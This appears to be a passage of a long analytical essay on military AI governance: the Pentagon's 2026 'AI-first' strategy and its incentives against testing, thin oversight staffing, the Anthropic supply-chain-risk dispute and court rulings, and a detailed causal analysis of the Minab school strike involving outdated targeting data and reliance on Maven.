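The reliable check is to trace each claim to its original source. At two minutes per claim, a file of 20 claims takes 40 minutes, and a large military could staff that work for 340 targets a day. But War on the Rocks also reports Project Maven's claim that it has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. Checking that many files would take more than 400 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Software could shorten the work by linking each claim to the passage it came from, as long as someone still opens the link and reads the passage.

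## Why do armed forces deploy AI before safeguards are ready?

Competition with other states gives an army a reason to deploy language models before it has hired enough analysts to check their output, even when it knows the models produce made-up details. Its own rules about funding, approval and promotion can give it other reasons. These reasons are easiest to study in the United States, where the Pentagon has published its AI strategy, government auditors have examined its oversight, and a supplier has fought it in court.

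### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum committing the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells senior officials and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system does what people intend.

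Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk, and the balance between them surely depends on the use. A chatbot that misunderstands a request for a leave form wastes a few minutes. Yet he wants the same preference for speed in all seven of the strategy's "pace-setting projects", which include general-purpose AI for three million staff and AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

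The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly these projects deploy and update their software, and report the figures to the deputy secretary every month. It also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. A programme manager who spends two months on extra tests will therefore look slow in two monthly reports, and the speed figures will not measure any harm the tests prevented.

Suppose she loses 2 points of standing with her superiors if she delays deployment to run tests. The tests have a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise do 50 points of harm, so they are worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 points to the armed forces, well above the loss from the delay. But if investigators would trace the harm to her only one time in five, her expected loss from skipping the tests is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. That is less than the 2 points she would lose by delaying, so she does better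 by skipping them. With these invented numbers, she would test only if the chance of the harm being traced to her were above 40 percent.

Hegseth wants funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it contributes to missions. Usage figures make a system look less successful each time officers rightly avoid it in a situation it handles badly. Measures of mission impact could include wrongful strikes as a mark against a system, but he does not ask for this. He also orders a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to include it whether or not it helps.

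Hegseth also wants arrangements with AI companies that let the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A supplier that insisted on a 90-day military evaluation would miss the target and might lose the contract to a less careful one. In 30 days, evaluators can rerun a stored set of test questions, but they can't learn how officers use a model over several months. However, the target doesn't require any unit to switch to a new model on day 30, and some new models will be safer than the ones they replace.

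A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from a statute. It can't release anyone from the law of war, but much of what governs military AI in the United States is internal policy, including the Pentagon's directive requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. Hegseth does not tell the board to waive that directive. Still, project leaders can now ask the board each month to remove requirements, and testers have no equivalent place to ask for more.

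Hegseth includes "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He may want to remove obstacles that slow testing, which would help safety as well as speed, or he may regard testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

Finally, he gave the Pentagon's purchasing chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Contracting officers then have little reason to accept a supplier's safety limits, even sensible ones, because doing so means departing from the standard terms.

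### Who is left to check

The strategy added work to an oversight system that was already short of people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 378 AI uses across the Pentagon in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and lawful AI "Responsible AI". It adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six "tenets" for applying them in 2021, and drew up a plan with 64 tasks in 2022.

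In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, which makes 126 uses for each person. The three do not have to inspect every use themselves, because the individual services and agencies apply the tenets. The division's role is to give them guidance and expertise.

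A council in which these services and agencies discuss problems with safeguards did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of them told GAO that closer cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. Officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. Hegseth's strategy did not cause it, because the gap began before he took office.

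The Pentagon's AI office also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in August 2025, and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's job includes setting up the Barrier Removal Board, so one official is in charge both of clearing obstacles to AI and of the office that oversees its responsible use.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including software for recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is not a bad sign in itself, since teams that look for risks usually find some. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after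 deployment.

Most of the ten had at least begun to apply the tenets, and some of their projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these gaps are. But the gaps don't break a binding rule, because the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told the interviewer.

Independent oversight of testing has shrunk too. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee realistic tests of new weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff roughly in half, to 46. He argued that the office duplicated the services' work and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of the tests themselves, but the cut leaves fewer people who can tell Congress that a test was too easy without putting their own programme at risk.

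The Pentagon also cut the staff of a programme, begun in 2022, that helps commanders prevent and investigate civilian harm. These staff can find out who now uses a building or how people move through a neighbourhood, information that a vision model cannot get from the shape of a roof.

### The case for speed

People who want the Pentagon to move faster are right that software approval is slow. New software needs an Authorization to Operate, a formal decision that it is secure enough for a military network, which can take 12 to 18 months to get. If a company replaces its model every six months, soldiers receive one that is two or three versions old. Hegseth's strategy includes a sensible remedy called reciprocity, in which one part of the Pentagon accepts an authorization issued by another. This saves time without skipping a check, as long as both parts use the software in similar conditions.

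Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose 4 of an army's 100 monthly strikes hit the wrong target. New software would probably reduce this to 2, but there is a 25 percent chance that it has a hidden fault, which would raise the number to 12. Two months of tests would reveal the fault, and so would one month of closely monitored use, after which the army would go back to its old tools. Over two months, the army would expect 7 wrong strikes if it used the software immediately, compared with 8 if it kept its old tools during the tests.

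| What the army does | Expected wrongful strikes in the first year |
|---|---|
| Fields the software at once and never checks it | 54 |
| Waits 12 months for approval | 48 |
| Tests for two months, then decides | 33 |
| Fields it at once, monitors it closely for a month, then decides | 32 |

Without checks, the army can expect 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5 wrongful strikes a month. Once it knows whether the software is faulty, it can choose the better tool, and the figure falls to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5.

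In this example, a year's wait is almost as harmful as having no safeguard. Monitored early use does slightly better than testing first, which supports Hegseth's wish to put AI in operators' hands and gather feedback "within days not years". But that result depends on someone noticing the wrongful strikes quickly. If noticing them took six months instead of one, the total would rise from 32 to 42, and testing first would be clearly better. Officers may never learn that a strike hit civilians, whereas a clerk soon sees when AI fills in a form wrongly.

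The example also holds the number of strikes constant, although faster targeting may increase it.

### When a shortage of staff slows everything

Some checks would take just as long with more staff. For example, testers who need images of snow have to wait for winter unless someone already has some. A 30-day target conflicts with checks like these.

In other cases, reviews are delayed mostly because there are too few reviewers. If 60 systems need review each year and each reviewer can complete ten, a team of three will complete 30 and fall another 30 behind every year. Project leaders will then ask for waivers, rightly complaining that the process is too slow. A team of six would review all 60 without dropping any requirements.

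Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as AI that works in operations. The Pentagon's 2022 plan similarly presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption by giving people reasons to trust the technology. An officer who has seen a vision model fail, and doesn't know when it will fail again, may switch it off, as special forces in Somalia did with an early version of Maven.

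GAO recommends that the Pentagon deal with the staffing shortage and give the council a charter. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ, but the AI office had told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during its reorganisation. It is hard to justify leaving them empty for the sake of speed, because seven salaries are a tiny part of what the Pentagon wants to spend on AI, and the new staff would help projects get through their reviews.

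Better testing policy could also make deployment faster and safer. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes 13 GAO recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies to get weapons to troops sooner. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies record what they learn from buying AI and apply it to later purchases. An agency that keeps no such record may repeat an expensive mistake, losing time and compromising safety.

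### Google, Anthropic and the limits that suppliers set

Suppliers can provide a safeguard by refusing some kinds of work. After its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

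Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but it did not refuse military work in general. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), the US used Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

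The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", and Anthropic would not give up its two limits. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

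The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This casts doubt on the claim that Claude posed an urgent danger, although a command can hardly replace its software overnight in the middle of a war. It also shows how dependent an armed force can become on a model before it and the developer have agreed on the terms of use. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities.

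The Pentagon has gone from one supplier of advanced models on its classified networks to eight. It now depends less on any single company, which makes a company's refusal a weaker safeguard. If each of the eight independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain use, the chance of all eight refusing would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. In practice their decisions are not independent, because each company can see what happened to Anthropic.

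Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most ever raised in a share listing, so investors evidently thought it could do without the Pentagon. A start-up whose only customers are armed forces would find it much harder to refuse them.

Suppliers can also influence what an armed force wants to buy. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend future military capabilities. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued, alleging that the Pentagon had broken a law on the openness and balance of advisory committees. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November a judge ordered the panel's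 records to be preserved but has not decided the case. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says that taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts.

It makes sense to consult people who build weapons when designing future ones, but a founder who sells autonomous weapons has an obvious interest in advising that the country needs them quickly.

### What the courts have decided

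The Pentagon issued two designations, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set one aside. The law behind that designation defines a supply-chain risk as involving sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech rights under the First Amendment because it wanted to make a public example of the company.

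On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This second law has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

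On this reasoning, almost any restriction a developer builds into a model could count as manipulation if the Pentagon objects to it. A refusal to help design a nerve agent is also something the company "does". The Pentagon would have no reason to object to that refusal, but the definition largely lets the Pentagon decide which restrictions count as manipulation.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

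### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that an elected government should decide how the country fights, and that a private company's executives, whom voters cannot remove, should have no veto. Commanders also need to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. The court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary.

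Michael complains that the company's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, so the two sides appear to disagree about what the limits are as well as who should set them.

One argument for contractual limits is that a developer usually knows more than its customer about where its product fails. A helicopter manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly in certain weather without taking over its command. An "any lawful use" clause is also only as protective as the law, and states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. A contract may therefore contain the only written limits on uses that the law does not yet cover.

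Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argue that Hegseth should have identified a specific threat and considered alternatives before deciding, but instead announced his decision and justified it afterwards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warn that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes.

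The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is a good reason to buy from another supplier, since a government and a supplier can each decline the other's terms. It is a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude in their Pentagon work, because the government could instead have required that no essential function depend on Claude. The practical worry that part of a weapon could stop working does support some rule for contractors, since that would be a problem no matter who installed the part.

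A company's terms are an unreliable safeguard. The company can drop them, as Google did, and the public may never see the contract. Training a model to refuse some requests also creates opacity, because an officer may not be able to predict which ones it will refuse. Rules set by Congress would avoid most of these problems and would bind all eight suppliers as well as the Pentagon.

### A British comparison

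Britain also wants its armed forces to adopt technology faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set a target of signing contracts for new commercial technology within three months. But in November 2024 the Ministry of Defence had already issued JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that includes a directive its staff must follow. Among other things, it requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. The American tenets are not binding in this way, and four of the ten projects GAO examined did not fully reflect them in their requirements.

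The comparison suggests that a ministry can demand speed without treating its safeguards as optional. It does not show that British systems are safer in use, because a named officer without staff or time could still approve a bad system.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

By late November 2026 Congress had not decided which AI guardrails, if any, to include in its annual defence bill for 2027. The House of Representatives passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That version would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A record of incidents could give programme managers less incentive to skip tests, because someone would be more likely to trace any resulting harm to their decision.

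The House committee combined incident reporting with a measure for faster deployment. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models that also covers their security authorization and governance. The two measures fit together well if incident reports can delay or stop a deployment. If the reports only go into a database, the framework will mainly speed up deployment.

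The Senate's version of the defense bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved by 18 votes to 9 in June, is less far along in Congress but deals more directly with lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The bill would also allow the Pentagon to set up a separate command for autonomous systems and would promote wider use of AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

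On 14 July the full Senate failed to open debate on the bill, by 50 votes to 46. The Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the overall level of spending, rather than AI. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, which leaves the current Republican majority little time to finish the bill before the next Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and notes that Democrats have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts.

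Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the bill and the defence budget together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Until then, neither the incident programme nor Kelly's provision is law, but Hegseth's monthly speed reports do not need a vote in Congress.

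## What caused the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, with children and teachers inside. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* calls it the deadliest American targeting error of this century by child casualties. Seven weeks earlier, Hegseth had told commanders in his strategy to accept the risks of moving fast. Critics quickly suspected AI because US forces had drawn up their target list with Maven.

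### The state of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. He ordered an investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by September. In October Hegseth's advisers told some staff that they planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It was apparently still unreleased in late November. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, so the 30 days may not start soon.

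The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper came closest in May, when he told Congress the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). According to KTNV, President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings. In July he said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

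Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that as of early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, for the full review of imagery and other intelligence that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this review. One of Cohen's sources disagreed and thought both could have been done at the same time.

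Unnamed officials may want to shift blame to another agency or to software, and their early accounts conflicted. In March, one person told reporters that the target list had identified the school building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the area (The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026)). Later accounts agree that the records showed a military facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force. The building's history is more certain because anyone can check it against commercial satellite images.

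### How a school stayed on a target list

Images from 2013 show the building inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016, a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had a sports field and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

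The DIA maintains a database of potential targets and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The entry for the school still described a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and noted them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the database planners use to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff reviewed the building several more times in later years and nobody corrected the entry. It also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date.

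The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. In 2020 the GAO described its deficiencies as "long-standing". A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Both systems are now in use, but MIDB remains the authoritative record, including for lists of places US forces must not strike.

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

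Maven also suggested targets in this campaign, ranked them and gave their coordinates. Military Times reports that Claude helped with the ranking and drafted legal justifications for strikes. No published evidence shows whether Claude handled the school's file. CNN's sources said Centcom created the coordinates from outdated DIA information, and a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

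Cohen reports that senior officers bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved the strikes for the sake of "expediency". According to Common Dreams' summary of an earlier CNN report, the officers were warned that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff reviewed the site. Commanders can also order a check called target vetting, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. It is unclear whether Centcom did so, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

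### The strike and the number of dead

Officials involved in the inquiry said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds, while Just Security puts the number at three. A father waiting at the door told the Post he had heard three or four large explosions, some of which may have been strikes on the base next door. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the result of the first impact before the later missiles arrived, but no answer has been made public.

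Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. Shalev gives two of the counts in the table. Türk (2026), the UN's human rights chief, gave another in a speech in March, and CNN cites Iranian state media for its count. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats a figure Iranian authorities gave to *The New York Times*. It also matched some names on lists of the dead with those on body bags and coffins.

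| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| Reported toll cited by Türk | 168 | Total only |
| Iranian authorities, to *The New York Times* | At least 175 | Total only |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The investigative outlet Drop Site News also reported 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Its figures match the prosecutor's, so they may not be a separate count. The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, which suggests that somebody confused the two. The lower figures are the most detailed and probably the closest to the truth.

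### Poor data

The outdated entry is the clearest cause. Correcting it would have taken the building off the list, and there is no sign that anyone meant to attack a school. An outdated map also reportedly led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and in the mid-2010s some American targeting data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The technology that failed was a 1980s database that was not connected to another tool. It had been failing for years, under presidents of both parties, before the United States used Maven in a war with Iran. No official has reported that a vision model mistook the school for a barracks, so Maven's poor scores for recognising objects in bad weather have no known bearing on the strike.

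But the entry had been wrong for about a decade without causing any deaths. The error explains how the school could become a target, but not why nobody caught it when the United States decided to attack.

### Time pressure and where it came from

Officials from the inquiry say that the demand for a huge first assault left less time to finalise targets. The warnings were bypassed, reportedly because commanders did not want to delay the target lists.

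An analyst can compare an old satellite image of a target with a recent one and search for the address online in an hour. At that rate, 25 analysts working eight-hour days could have checked 1,000 targets in five days. A full update takes much longer. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the United States set out to update several thousand old targets there, and needed more than a year for the critical ones. Planners who had no time for a full update in February could still have done the quick check, starting with sites near homes.

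More time might have made no difference, because staff had reviewed the building repeatedly in quieter years without changing its entry. The haste mattered mainly because it removed a last chance to recheck the entry after someone had pointed out that the information was old.

The war plan explains this pressure much better than rivalry over AI does. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, and their stated aim in striking so much at once was to stop Iran from hitting back. That is an old reason for a large opening attack, and it would apply even if neither side had AI. Iran had no targeting software that Centcom needed to outpace. Hegseth's strategy may have encouraged a general preference for speed, but no official has connected it to the decisions about Minab.

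AI may have affected the size of the assault. If older tools could prepare only a tenth as many targets, as the CSIS figures imply, planners would have had to limit the first day to about 100. The school might have been left off that shorter list, though it might equally have stayed on because planners gave the Guard's navy such high priority. A slower campaign would at least have left more days to review the remaining targets.

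### Trusting a check that did not exist

Officials in the inquiry said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand tools such as Maven differently from what the contract provides.

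If the officials are right, automation bias led to an error of omission. Staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, while its maker thought this was the government's job. Palantir's denial may therefore describe the contract correctly and still leave a question about training. Palantir has former senior officers working inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it had some opportunity to discover what its users believed.

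Reports of bypassed warnings complicate this account. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If the same people saw those alerts, they can't have taken a lack of warnings as a sign that the data was current. Both accounts could be true if junior staff relied on Maven while senior commanders overrode warnings in another system, but public reporting does not establish that this happened.

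The opacity of neural networks seems to have mattered very little. Even if Maven had explained perfectly that it recommended the site because it was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, the Guard's navy was a priority, and a Tomahawk could reach it, an officer could have followed every step and the first would still have been false. Staff needed much simpler information. The manual could have stated that Maven did not check whether entries were still true, and the screen could have shown the date when somebody last confirmed this one.

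Software could have made the old error more convincing. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's label without checking it, the AI may have "laundered" the error into the plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible because an entry with a rank and coordinates looks better checked than the same entry in an old database. It remains a hypothesis until the Pentagon releases records of what officers saw on their screens.

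### Missing staff

Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm programme had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Officials said the team did not review the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

At an hour per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about 12 and a half working days, compared with 125 for one person. A team of ten would also have had a fair chance of noticing a school with a website, though officials are unsure whether such a review would have raised questions about the site. Even a full team would have made no difference if planners had still left the team out, so the cuts and that decision together explain the strike better than the cuts alone.

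Many DIA analysts work inside Centcom, but a person familiar with targeting told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, says targeting had already declined as a career while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the posts. He also thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

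### Did people or AI cause it?

Within three weeks of the strike, former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images to build target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They thought the AI then in use mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that Centcom would have listed long before. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates someone gave it.

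They were right about where the error began, and the Belgrade bombing shows that an army can make the same mistake without AI. But Albergotti went too far in calling the suspicion of AI wrong, given what officials from the inquiry have since said about reliance on Maven. Software can make an error harder to notice even when people are to blame for it. On present evidence, Maven was at most a contributing cause, through misplaced trust and perhaps through the number of targets it let planners attack at once.

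Albergotti also argues that better use of AI could have prevented the strike. Reviewers who spotted an anomaly in the last day or two before the strike could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the site, though it is unclear whether any did. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public sources such as Google Maps, so that a person can look into any conflict. This seems a good idea. If the check flagged 50 out of 1,000 targets, analysts could spend an hour on each and finish in about six shifts.

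A useful flag has to be specific. If intelligence on many Iranian targets was more than ten years old, as the law professor Adil Haque has pointed out, a general warning about old data would apply to much of the list and would not make the school stand out. A notice that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates would be much harder to dismiss, but it would help only if someone stopped to read it.

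### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published the most detailed official finding so far. It found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

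The mission had written to Washington three times and got no reply. After publication, the Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion that the school was "the intended point of impact", since missiles hit it more than once. This rules out a stray missile, but officers may still have believed they were aiming at a naval facility. Just Security doubts that prosecutors could prove the intent and knowledge generally required by the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American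 military law more realistic, because prosecutors would only have to prove that someone had a duty to check and neglected it.

The reported warnings strengthen the case that commanders were reckless, but Just Security had thought them unlikely to be criminally liable unless someone had specifically warned them that the site was misclassified. The warnings CNN describes were about the age of the intelligence, and no one has reported that they mentioned a school. The warnings still make the responsibility gap look small here, because if CNN's sources are right, identifiable commanders knew the information was old and had the authority to order a new check.

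### Checks added since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also uses more public information in targeting and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

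The changes show that engineers could build, within months, the check that staff had wrongly assumed was there. They do not prove that the earlier system was defective or that Palantir was at fault. No one has published how many outdated entries the new functions miss.

Maven still can't correct an entry in the authoritative database, and according to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, no single system yet connects all the levels at which targeting happens. It is also unclear whether an unresolved flag now stops a strike or whether a commander in a hurry can still bypass it.

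## Are these the root causes, or are there deeper ones?

The rush before the Minab strike came mostly from a decision about how to open a war. This suggests a simpler explanation than competition, opacity, immature technology or institutional haste: leaders decide what an army may attack and how many civilian deaths it will accept, and software only carries out those decisions. If that is right, a ruthless government would kill more civilians with paper maps than a careful one would with Maven.

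### What leaders permit

Afghanistan provides some evidence for this view. From 2009 the international force there changed its policies to reduce the danger to civilians. Planners accounted for that danger better, and intelligence staff worked out what normal civilian life looked like in a place before judging what was suspicious. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, judged that these changes reduced civilian casualties "with no apparent cost to mission effectiveness". Troop numbers also changed in those years, so the policies may not explain the whole reduction. The policies also depended on surveillance, so technology helped commanders who had already decided to be careful. The reverse seems to have happened with Lavender, where a lower limit on civilian deaths would have ruled out many strikes whatever the software recommended.

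But leaders' choices do not explain harm that no leader was willing to accept, such as the deaths of the American and British airmen whom Patriot missiles shot down in 2003.

Software can also change the effect of a political decision. Suppose a government permits up to five civilian deaths per strike. If staff can prepare ten targets a day, the rule permits up to 50 civilian deaths a day. If software prepares 300 targets a day, the same rule permits up to 1,500 deaths, a number that the leaders who wrote the rule may never have considered.

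Political choice passes both tests for a root cause, because it recurs across armies and a different choice would prevent some deaths. But it does not replace the other causes. Leaders choose under pressure, sometimes from fear of a rival, so whether their choice is the deepest cause depends partly on how far back one traces the causes.

### Accidents that nobody intends

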